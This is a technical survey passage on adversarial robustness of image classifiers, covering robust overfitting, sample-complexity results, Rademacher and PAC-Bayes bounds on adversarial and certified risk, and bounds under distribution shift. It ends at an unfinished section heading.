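The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At each step an attack alters the training inputs to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. Like the network described earlier, it had an accuracy under attack about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, although it classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly. On MNIST the gap was small, and accuracy under attack was about 90%.

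Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training widens the gap between training and test error under attack. An ordinary network can usually keep training after it fits its data without losing test accuracy. Under adversarial training, the test error under attack dropped briefly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose until the end of the run, while the training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

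| Dataset | Permitted alteration | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick them. But a union bound over 200 saved versions of a network only raises Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 images from 1.2 to 2.0 points, so picking the lowest errors this way cannot explain the 8-point difference on CIFAR-10.

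The practical lesson was to stop training early. Plain adversarial training reached an error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 when stopped at the right moment, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties, data augmentation and larger networks, but only adding unlabelled images sometimes beat early stopping.

Recent papers still report robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it on CIFAR-10, where it is much milder at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the test robustness of a ResNet-18 rises and then falls during training, and presents a training method that avoids the fall by using a better substitute for the error under attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026)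 uses the difference between training and test accuracy under attack as a separate evaluation measure.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces the problem to memorisation. It shuffles the labels of training images from which the network learns nothing useful for new inputs. A ResNet-18 still reached almost 100% accuracy under attack on these images, and its test robustness declined as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did serious damage. Adversarial training can therefore memorise arbitrary labels on part of the data, much as ordinary training can on all of it.

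Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate.

### A task where robustness takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small, and constructed an example in which robustness provably needs more data. Each input is a vector of d numbers. For one class it is an unknown vector θ plus Gaussian noise, and for the other it is −θ plus Gaussian noise. The vector θ has length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

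One training example is enough to get an ordinary error below 1%. Multiplying the example by its label, +1 or −1, gives the weights of a suitable linear classifier. If the adversary may change each of an example's d numbers by up to ε, the same method needs about ε²√d examples, and it averages the products of example and label to get the weights. No other algorithm can manage with far fewer, because with fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, every algorithm's error under attack is close to 50%.

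The table shows this calculation for d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and ε = 0.25, where every entry of θ is +1 or −1. A positive score means a correct answer.

| Training examples | Average score | Largest reduction by the adversary | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million | 0.6% | 100% |
| 25 | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | almost 0 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.0 million | 0.4 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |

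The adversary changes each number by only an eightieth of the noise already in it, but can push every number in the harmful direction at once, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, so the absolute weights add up to 16 million. The noise in the weights is unrelated to a new input, so its effects on the score mostly cancel out, but the adversary knows the weights and can choose each change to lower the score. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n.

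Schmidt and colleagues prove the limit for all algorithms by drawing θ at random. When the sample is small, the best estimate of θ has only entries smaller than ε. The adversary can subtract this estimate from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. Given the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The ln d appears because even the largest of the d entries has to be smaller than ε.

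For other populations, a suitable classifier can be robust without extra examples. In a second example, every number in an input is +1 or −1, and the noise flips some of the signs. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every number back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and can learn to be robust from one example. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

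Experiments on photographs also suggest that robustness needs more training data, although the proof covers only Gaussian clouds. On more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018 to 74%, which Brau and colleagues report for a network trained on 300 million generated images. Better networks and training methods probably contributed to this rise too.

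### Rademacher complexity under attack

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated how much an adversary adds to Rademacher complexity, the ability of a class of classifiers to fit random labels. For a linear classifier with weights w and an adversary who can change each of d numbers by up to ε, the score on a correctly labelled input falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of w is at most W, this sum can be as large as W√d. The reduction is the same for every example, so it can help to fit random labels only as far as the n coin tosses fail to balance, which is typically by about 1/√n. Therefore

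complexity under attack ≤ ordinary complexity + εW√d / √n.

Yin and colleagues also proved that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times the added term, so growth with √d is unavoidable. If the limit W applies to ‖w‖₁ instead, the added term shrinks to εW/√n and no longer depends on the dimension. In their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, penalising ‖w‖₁ narrowed the gap between training and test error under attack, and adding dimensions widened it. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) later showed exactly when the added term depends on the dimension for other types of alteration.

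For images, the factor √d increases the bound only slightly. The ordinary complexity is at most WB/√n, where B is the typical length of an input, and ε√d is the Euclidean length of the largest permitted change. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that length is 1.74 and B is about 30, so the adversary adds about 6% to the bound. For larger images, B grows in proportion to √d, so the percentage stays about the same.

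For ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most r, Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times r(B + ε√d)/√n. The adversary's share of this bound is again small for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, Khim and Loh (2018) derived upper bounds for networks by imagining a stronger adversary, who can choose a different alteration for every path from input to output. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million such paths. Their bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and they concluded that adversarial alterations have only "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation. But the training error in their bound must also be measured against this imaginary adversary, which can make it much larger than the real error under attack.

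### The spectral-norm bound under attack

The spectral-norm bound for deep networks is hard to extend to attacks. Its proof adds noise to the weights and checks that the scores hardly change, but changing the weights also changes the most harmful alteration of the input, and the two effects together could be large. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, therefore studied particular attacks and assumed that the loss has a gradient of at least κ at every input near the data. Their bound goes to infinity as κ approaches zero. Their training method, which limits the spectral norms, raised the test accuracy of an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 11 points under three kinds of attack.

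Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the assumption by using the smallest margin within distance R of an input instead of following the attack. Suppose this smallest margin is 2.0 with the original weights, and the noise changes the margin at any fixed point within that distance by at most 0.3. The new minimum is at most 2.3, because the margin at the point where it was 2.0 can rise by at most 0.3. It is at least 1.7, because every original margin was at least 2.0 and can fall by at most 0.3. The minimum therefore changes by at most 0.3, even if it moves to a different point. The only difference from the ordinary proof is that a point near an input can have a norm up to R larger than the input's, so B in the bound becomes B + R.

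For CIFAR-10 and R = 0.5, this makes the bound less than 2% larger if the weights and the margin γ stay the same, so the formula alone cannot account for a gap of about 50 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights explain the gap, because spectral complexity was much larger in adversarially trained networks. This is weak evidence, since the spectral-norm bound ranked most pairs of ordinary networks in the wrong order. Its values under attack are also useless as error limits, exceeding 10⁹ for VGG networks (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. Mustafa and colleagues obtained a bound below 100% by giving the network random weights.

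### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proposed that robustness is also hard to achieve because a network may need far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to merely fit them. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result, known as the law of robustness. If n inputs of dimension d have noisy labels, a network needs at least on the order of nd weights to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d.

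The product nd comes from a union bound. The law assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of a random input is rarely far from its average. For inputs of length about 1 and a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a large deviation is roughly e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants. To fit noisy labels, the function must deviate at a fixed fraction of the n inputs, which has probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

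For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. That is 13 times the number of weights in ResNet18 and about 1,500 times the 103,000 weights that are enough if the fit need not be smooth. These figures are rough, because the law leaves out constants and photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights need not be smooth. Rice and colleagues found that larger networks still suffered from robust overfitting. The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise in the labels, for example because training stopped early, and it does not cover new inputs. According to More and colleagues, Bubeck and Sellke called the connection to robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem".

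More and colleagues try to make this connection for a squared loss. If the labels contain noise with variance 0.1, no predictor can have an average loss below 0.1 on new inputs. A predictor with L = 1 that fits the training data perfectly has a training loss of at most 0.01 under attacks of length 0.1. Under attack, the gap between its training loss and its loss on new inputs is therefore at least 0.09. But the gap would be at least 0.10 without an adversary, so it comes from fitting noise rather than from the attack. Their general lower limit on L is also weak because it grows only like n^(1/d), which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004.

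### Dividing the inputs into cells

Robustness might also help prove that a network generalises. If a classifier labels a training image correctly and gives every nearby image the same label, it should also label similar new images correctly. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, credit Xu and Mannor with proving in 2010 that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is robust in a suitable sense.

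The argument divides all possible examples into K cells before the training data are drawn, so that examples in the same cell have the same label and similar inputs. Suppose the loss on a new example differs by at most τ from the loss on any training example in the same cell. The risk can then exceed the training error for two reasons. The loss can vary within a cell, which adds at most τ, and some cells may have a higher probability than their share of the training data.

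The second effect adds at most the largest amount by which the probability of any group of cells exceeds the group's share of the sample. There are 2^K possible groups, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ training error + τ + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and certificates can remove τ. Suppose the cells are so small that any two inputs in a cell are within R of each other. If a training example is correctly classified and certified at radius R, the classifier is also correct on every new example in that cell. Counting all other training examples as errors gives the same formula, with τ = 0 and the certified error in place of the training error. Certificates at radius R + r would also bound the adversarial risk at radius r.

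The margin grows quickly because the number of cells increases exponentially with the number of pixel values. For changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, each value has to be divided into 32 intervals. With 50,000 training images, ten classes and δ = 0.05, a dataset with one pixel value per image would have 320 cells and a margin of 4.7 percentage points. Two pixel values would give 10,240 cells and a margin of 27 points, and three would give a margin of 151 points, which is already useless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which gives about 10^4625 cells.

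Most of these cells contain only meaningless patterns, and Kawaguchi and colleagues used this to refine the bound in 2022. Their version replaces K with T, the number of cells that contain training data, except inside a logarithm. Ignoring constants, the margin is about √(T ln K / n). If 50,000 examples fall into only 100 of a million cells, the margin is about 17 percentage points, whereas the older formula gives over 200. For CIFAR-10 with cells of the size above, however, almost every photograph has its own cell, so T is about 50,000. Since ln K is about 10,600, the margin is over 10,000 percentage points.

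Dividing the input space into larger cells reduces the number of cells, but certificates then no longer cover them and the loss can vary a lot within each one. Than and Phan published a bound based on such a partition in 2025, and Bazinet and colleagues computed it for the two networks they had certified through surrogates. The upper limit on error was 86.6% for the MNIST network and 90.6% for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 90% for random guessing. Even to get these values, they had to build the partition from held-out images, which the original method does not do. The bound hardly distinguishes an easy dataset from a harder one, although it is far better than the norm-based limits for the same networks.

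### Feeding verified regions into a bound

Walker and Lomuscio start from a hold-out bound for a fixed network and suppose that a verifier has found a region Δ in which the network makes no errors. This avoids covering the whole input space. Δ must not depend on the test examples, and they assume that its probability p_Δ under the population is known.

They do not test the method on a real network, but they calculate what it would achieve with 100 test examples, 5% errors and δ = 0.05. By their formula, a verified region with 21% of the probability would cut the chance that the bound fails from 5% to 2.5%. They say that the same region would halve the bound, but the formula reduces Hoeffding's margin only from 12.2 points to about 10.9. They also say that halving the margin without the region would take 4,300% more test data, when 300% more is enough. With the same 100 examples and no verified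 region, an exact hold-out bound limits the risk to 10.2%, a margin of 5.2 points.

The proof also wrongly treats test examples inside Δ as adding nothing to the difference between the risk and the test error, when each of them pulls the test error below the risk. Suppose a network is always right on one half of the population and always wrong on the other. The number of test errors then varies like the number of heads in fair coin flips, so the test error is no more reliable than it would be without a verified region. With 10,000 test examples and a failure probability of 6 in a million, the closed-form bound gives a margin of 2 percentage points. For this network, the true probability that the test error is more than 2 percentage points too low is about 30 in a million.

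All of the network's errors lie outside the verified region, so its risk is at most 1 − p_Δ, where p_Δ is the probability that an input falls inside the region. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating p_Δ from another sample. If that sample has labels, a developer can get a hold-out bound at least as good by counting the network's errors on it. If everything close to a labelled image could be assumed to have the same true label, unlabelled inputs would be enough, and the method would save labels.

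For photographs, though, the regions that verifiers can handle probably contain almost none of the population. Certified radii on CIFAR-10 are mostly below 2, while the images have a length of about 30, and a new photograph is very unlikely to fall within a certified radius of an old one. *Tightening the Verification of PAC Bounds using Formal Verification Results*, a plain-language summary of the work, acknowledges that the work's practical benefit "remains to be seen" and urges verification researchers to aim for regions with more probability instead of more volume.

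## Bounding certified risk from the training data

PAC-Bayes bounds don't require cells or verified regions. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it applies to certified risk if the loss counts every uncertified example as an error. Mustafa and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to compute, from training data, what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds on the adversarial risk of neural networks.

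### A loss that counts uncertified examples as errors

The classifier randomises both its weights and its input. For each input, it draws one set of weights from the posterior Q and keeps it fixed while taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. For any fixed weights, this vote is a smoothed classifier, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives it a certified radius.

The robust loss is 0 if the vote gives the correct label and has a certificate at radius R, and 1 otherwise. With noise of σ = 0.5 and R = 0.5, for example, a training image counts as a success only if at least 84% of its noisy copies get the correct label. The robust loss is never below the adversarial loss, and its average over the weights and the population is the certified risk of Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

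adversarial risk of Q ≤ certified risk of Q ≤ kl⁻¹( certified error of Q on n examples, (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n ).

The theorem would also hold for the adversarial loss itself, but nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network. An attack may miss the most harmful alteration, so the error measured under attack could be too low to give a valid bound. In the average, the adversary can choose an alteration after seeing the weights drawn for that input, which makes the guarantee stronger than most uses require.

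Mustafa and colleagues argue that random weights make smoothing the inputs especially important. For a linear classifier with weights w, changing the input by a vector of length R can lower the score by up to R times the length of w. If w has length 1 and 3,072 entries, adding noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each entry increases its length to about 1.5. An adversary can then lower the score by about 50% more, although the classifier is the same on average. Smoothing the inputs limits how fast the vote can change, whatever the weights are.

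### Computing the bound

The certified error of Q is an average over infinitely many networks, each of which takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies. Mustafa and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw 300 sets of weights from the posterior.
2. For each set of weights and each training example, run the usual smoothing procedure, with 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate class, 10,000 to estimate its vote and a failure probability of α = 0.001.
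3. Count an error if the candidate is not the correct label or has no certificate at R.

The bound can fail if the training examples don't represent the population, the 300 networks don't represent the posterior, or unusually many certificates are wrong. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the bound holds with probability at least 97%. To correct for wrong certificates, the calculation adds α and a tiny margin to the observed error. It then applies the kl inverse twice, first for the sampled networks and then for the training examples.

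The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the weight correction. The main text's theorem divides ln(2/δ′) by the number of training examples, where δ′ is the failure probability for the sampled weights. The appendix restates the theorem with the number of sampled networks as the divisor, although its proof still uses the number of training examples. The restated theorem is right, because all training examples share the same 300 sampled networks. For an observed certified error of 40% on 15,000 examples, the correction is 1.3 percentage points with the main text's formula and 9.4 with the restated one. Even with a KL divergence of zero, the final bounds would be 43% and 51% respectively. Mustafa and colleagues report that their bounds barely exceed the certified error on test images. This fits the smaller correction better, so their published curves may be several percentage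 points too low.

Drawing new weights for every training example would make the main text's formula valid, because there would be at least as many independent draws as examples. Alternatively, a single network can be drawn from the posterior and kept, as described earlier for ordinary risk, so that the guarantee covers a network with fixed weights. The log-ratio of the posterior and prior densities then replaces the KL divergence, and the correction for sampled weights disappears. On 15,000 examples, this reduces the number of passes through a network from about 45 billion to 150 million.

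### Training and results

The training objective is the formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues favoured for ordinary risk,

( √(a + K/2) + √(K/2) )²,

where a is now the training error under attack and K is the second argument of the kl inverse above. Each training step draws one set of weights and runs a ten-step attack on a vote of only four noisy copies. It replaces the error count with a smooth loss and gives the KL term a tenth of its normal weight. These shortcuts cannot invalidate the final bound, because the theorem covers every posterior, however the developer found it.

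| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.8 million | 41 million |
| Convolutional and fully connected layers | 2 + 2 | 13 + 3 |
| Share of training data used to learn the prior | 50% | 70% |
| Examples left for the bound | 30,000 | 15,000 |

Training and certification for CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The paper plots the bounds as curves against R but doesn't list their values. The bounds stayed below 100% on both datasets, and adversarial training lowered the certified error without noticeably widening the gap between it and the bound.

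The results depended on the learned prior. Without one, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing, and the gap on MNIST was much wider. The prior could also overfit. In early CIFAR-10 experiments without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the prior's training error was close to zero, but the posterior's stayed at about 50%. Removing the KL term from the objective reduced the training error but made the bound vacuous.

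The gap was about the same for the two networks, which Mustafa and colleagues take as evidence that KL divergence measures complexity better than the number of weights does. The comparison is weak because the dataset and the share of data used for the prior also differed. A learned prior can also keep the gap small for a network of any size, because most of the learning happens before the examples used to compute the bound are introduced.

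Those examples would give a better guarantee if they were used as a hold-out set. If the network at the centre of the prior had a certified error of 40% on the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, an exact hold-out bound would limit its certified risk to about 41%, also with 97% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound from the restated theorem is at least 51% for the same observed error.

Smoothing the inputs clearly reduced adversarial error on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks with fixed weights, even with adversarial training, had a higher error under attack than the certified error of the smoothed networks. This comparison favours the ordinary networks, because an attack gives a lower bound on adversarial error and a certificate gives an upper bound. Smoothing a network only after training gave poor certificates.

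Reducing the noise level σ from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii but made them much weaker at radii of 0.7 and above. The number of noisy copies explains much of this weakening. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, lists three limitations of the method: it covers only networks with random weights, it covers only Euclidean alterations, and it requires a lot of computation. Keeping a single drawn network would remove the first limitation and much of the third.

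### PAC-Bayes bounds for randomly chosen alterations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoided certificates by bounding an easier quantity. They draw alterations at random from a distribution that can depend on the example, and define two risks for a weighted majority vote:

- The averaged risk is the probability that one random alteration makes the vote wrong.
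- The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of, say, 100 random alterations does.

Neither risk can exceed the adversarial risk, because the worst alteration does at least as much harm as any sampled one. An upper limit on either therefore doesn't limit the adversarial risk. Viallard and colleagues prove that the difference between the averaged risk and the adversarial risk is at most the total variation distance between the randomly altered examples and the worst-case ones, but Mustafa and colleagues point out that this distance is very hard to estimate.

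Viallard and colleagues ran their experiments on votes of decision trees, not deep networks, in tasks with two classes. They used about 7,000 examples to learn the trees and the prior, and 5,000 others to learn the posterior and compute the bound. They produced the alterations by attacking the vote under the prior and then adding a little uniform noise. The table shows the results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with attacks of Euclidean length 1 and trees that vote only yes or no.

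| Training | Averaged risk on test data | Bound on averaged risk | Averaged-max risk on test data | Bound on averaged-max risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial training | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 14.3% |

With adversarial training, a direct attack on the final vote succeeded on 2.8% of test images. This is below both bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee this result, because the bounds cover only alterations prepared against the prior's vote. Drawing more alterations per example does not tighten the bound on the averaged risk, since alterations of the same image are not independent evidence about new images.

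When the trees could cast votes between −1 and +1, the bound on the averaged-max risk rose from 14.3% to 138.9%, although the test risk hardly changed. The increase came from a term that is small only if the same alteration is the most harmful for nearly every tree.

### Smoothed majority votes

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a classifier that takes one majority vote over both noisy inputs and noisy weights. Unlike the network of Mustafa and colleagues, it gives the same answer every time, apart from sampling error. For two classes, the paper's theorem bounds the probability that the vote is wrong on a new input or anywhere within that input's certified radius.

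This guarantee bounds only the ordinary risk, because the certified radius differs from input to input and the vote's answer cannot change within it. An input on which the vote splits 51 to 49 still counts as a success if the answer is right, even though its radius is only 0.01 for σ = 0.5. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the certified risk at a radius fixed in advance.

Their formula also gives a smaller radius than necessary. For σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, it gives 0.51, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.64. The larger radius is valid here because the smoothing theorem also covers base classifiers with random weights.

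In the theorem, the noise level σ depends on the spectral norms, because noise in the inputs and weights must change the network's scores by less than an eighth of the margin parameter γ. In the earlier example of 18 layers with 512 units and a spectral norm of 2 each, σ would be about 7 × 10⁻¹², and the radius for a 90% vote would be about the same. Even orthogonal layers would allow a σ of only about one millionth. Jin and colleagues instead chose the largest noise that lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and 5 on the other datasets in their experiments. The certified accuracies they report were therefore measured on test images and do not follow from the bound.

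A training method motivated by the theorem penalises correlations between the network's outputs on noisy inputs, which tends to reduce the spectral norms. It increased certified robustness modestly on four datasets, including ImageNet, and lengthened training by at most 3.3%.

Two other papers build on margin-based bounds. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends them to networks that classify graphs, where the adversary alters a graph instead of an image. As in the work of Xiao and colleagues on image networks, the key step is to bound how much the margin under attack changes when the weights change. *S2O* (2026) uses such bounds as background for an adversarial training method based on second-order statistics of the weights, such as their correlations.

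### How much a tighter bound would add

Suppose a developer computes the bound on 50,000 training images with δ = 0.05 and can evaluate the posterior's certified error exactly. The table shows the guaranteed certified accuracy on new images for several KL divergences. A tighter bound would raise the guaranteed accuracy, as a smaller divergence does.

| KL divergence (nats) | Training certified error 40% | Training certified error 30% |
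|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| 500 | 52.9% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 57.6% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 59.1% | 69.1% |

The guarantee in the first row is at best marginally better than the 10% accuracy that a classifier gets by giving every image the same label. The second row is more realistic for a prior that uses no data, since Dziugaite and Roy needed at least 5,144 nats on a simplified version of MNIST. Cutting the divergence from 5,000 to 500 nats would raise the guarantee by 15 points, and cutting it to 50 would add another 5. Tightening the bound further could add at most 2.4 points, because the guarantee can't exceed the training certified accuracy of 60%. Better certificates or better training would raise that limit. Certifying another 10% of the training images correctly adds about 10 points to the guarantee in every row but the first.

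The ceiling may be lower than 60%, because adversarially trained networks are often much less robust on new images. If a network passes on 60% of its training images but only 45% of new ones, even a perfect bound would guarantee only 45%.

With a learned prior, there is little left to gain from theory. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached KL divergences of 3 to 30 nats on MNIST. At those values, with 15,000 examples left for the bound, a certified error of 40% would give a guaranteed certified accuracy of 56.5% to 58.1%. An exact hold-out bound on the same number of examples gives 59.3%. García-Pérez and colleagues likewise judge that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

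Improving the networks and their certificates could raise guaranteed accuracy much more than a tighter generalisation bound could. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 38 points below the best accuracy under attack, while a hold-out bound on 10,000 images lowers the guarantee by one point or less.

### Extending the surrogate method

Bazinet and colleagues bound the ordinary risk of a deployed network f by the risk of a surrogate h plus the probability that the two disagree. Agreement on unaltered images says little about attacks. A robust network and an ordinary one may agree on most photographs, although tiny alterations change the ordinary network's answer on nearly all of them. Against an adversary, any disagreement within the permitted distance has to count:

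adversarial risk of f ≤ adversarial risk of h + P(f and h disagree somewhere within R of the input).

This inequality is valid because it is the original one applied at the altered input, but its second term is hard to bound from above. An attack can find disagreements between the networks but cannot show that there are none, so the developer needs a proof that the networks agree throughout the neighbourhood.

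If h also has a certificate at the input, such a proof amounts to a certificate for f. Since h is constant in the neighbourhood and f agrees with h everywhere in it, f is constant there too. A surrogate therefore cannot make a network certifiable if no method can certify that network.

It can replace labels, however. Suppose f has a certificate at an input, gives the same answer there as h, and h is right. Then f is right throughout the neighbourhood. At least one of these conditions must fail whenever f fails the test for certified risk, so

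certified risk of f ≤ ordinary risk of h + P(f has no certificate or f and h give different answers).

The surrogate doesn't need to be certified or robust. Its ordinary risk can be bounded using PAC-Bayes, a short description or a hold-out set. Bounding the second term takes only unlabelled inputs that neither network was trained on, using binomial tail inversion. This removes the need to bound certified risk from training images, on which robust networks often perform much better than on new ones.

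Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 9%, and 36% of 9,000 unlabelled images either have no certificate or get different answers from the two networks. With a failure probability of 1%, the second term is at most 37.2%, so the certified risk of f is at most 9% + 37.2% = 46.2%. If the same images had labels and f had a certified error of 35% on them, a hold-out bound would be about 36.2%. As with ordinary risk, the method counts some images twice, so it is worth using only when labels are hard to get.

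Surrogates could also reduce the computation needed to certify a slightly modified network, such as one with rounded weights. With smoothing, the share of noisy copies on which the old and new networks disagree limits how much the vote can change. Suppose the old network classified 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image as A, with σ = 0.5. If the new network agrees with it on all of 1,000 further copies, the new network's vote share for A is at least 89.0%, which certifies a radius of 0.61. This bound fails with probability at most 0.2%, or 0.1% for each of the two estimates. If the developer instead tested only the new network on 1,000 copies and it classified 900 as A, the certified radius would be only about 0.56. Comparing the networks gives nearly the original radius of 0.63 with a hundredth of the computation, as long as the modification rarely changes the network's answers on noisy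 images.

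## What the combined guarantee leaves out: shifted data, other alterations and language models

A hold-out bound on certified risk assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the test data and that the adversary stays within the threat model. It also assumes that the property worth guaranteeing can be written down, which is easy for a class label but hard for a language model's behaviour.

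### When the population changes

Suppose a hospital's scan classifier has a certified risk of 1%, and all the failures come from an old scanner that produces 1% of the scans. If a second hospital uses the same classifier but takes half of its scans on such a machine, the certified risk there is 50%.

In general, let r be the density ratio, which is how many times as common an example is in the new population as in the old one. Then

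new certified risk = average over the old population of (r × failure),

where failure is 1 if the example fails the test and 0 otherwise. For the old scanner r is 50, and 50 × 1% = 50%. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, use this identity to compute PAC-Bayes bounds for a new population from labelled data on the old one, with a neural network that estimates r.

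Large ratios make such estimates noisy. With 10,000 scans from the first hospital, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, ten times the error with 10,000 scans from the second. Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.01 grows from 1.5 to 76 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large ratios may require larger samples, and its guarantee assumes that r is known. The usual methods also assume that the shift changes the inputs but not the correct label for any given input. In one of Enabe and Provasi's tests on real data, the bound held less often than promised, which they attribute to a shift in the labels.

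Without data from the new population, a developer can only assume a limit on the shift. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the standard proof that the risk can rise by at most this distance. The distance is 49 points between the two hospitals' populations, so the risk can be at most 50%, which is exactly the risk that occurs.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that do not overlap. Their proof treats a population as a vector whose entries are the square roots of the examples' probabilities. The squares add up to 1, so every such vector has length 1. The risk is the squared length of the part that belongs to failures, which makes it the squared sine of an angle. The angle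 between two populations has cosine 1 − H², and in the worst case the two angles add up:

new risk ≤ sin²( arcsin √(old risk) + arccos(1 − H²) ).

The bound applies to any yes-or-no failure, including a missing certificate. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Hellinger distance | Limit for an old certified risk of 1% | Limit for an old certified risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 47.0% |
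| 0.1 | 5.7% | 54.1% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 67.9% |
| 0.475 (the two hospitals) | 50.0% | 96.0% |

If one of ten equally common classes doubles its share, the Hellinger distance is 0.1. A change in class shares alone could then raise a risk of 1% to at most 2%. The limit of 5.7% is higher because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class shares for CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews, and found their limits valid but clearly above the actual errors. The method doesn't require knowledge of the network's interior, so it also works for large ImageNet classifiers. But the user has to supply H, and Weber and colleagues say that estimating it from data is largely an open problem.

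More training data does not reduce the amount that allowing for a shift adds to a bound. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) adds a term √(ρ/2) to a PAC-Bayes bound to cover shifts with a KL divergence of up to ρ. For ρ = 0.02 nats, this term is 10 percentage points, however many examples there are. The bound includes the term even if the population turns out not to change. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains this for financial markets, where a valid certificate has to cover the least favourable future mix of market conditions.

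### Bounds for a Wasserstein ball

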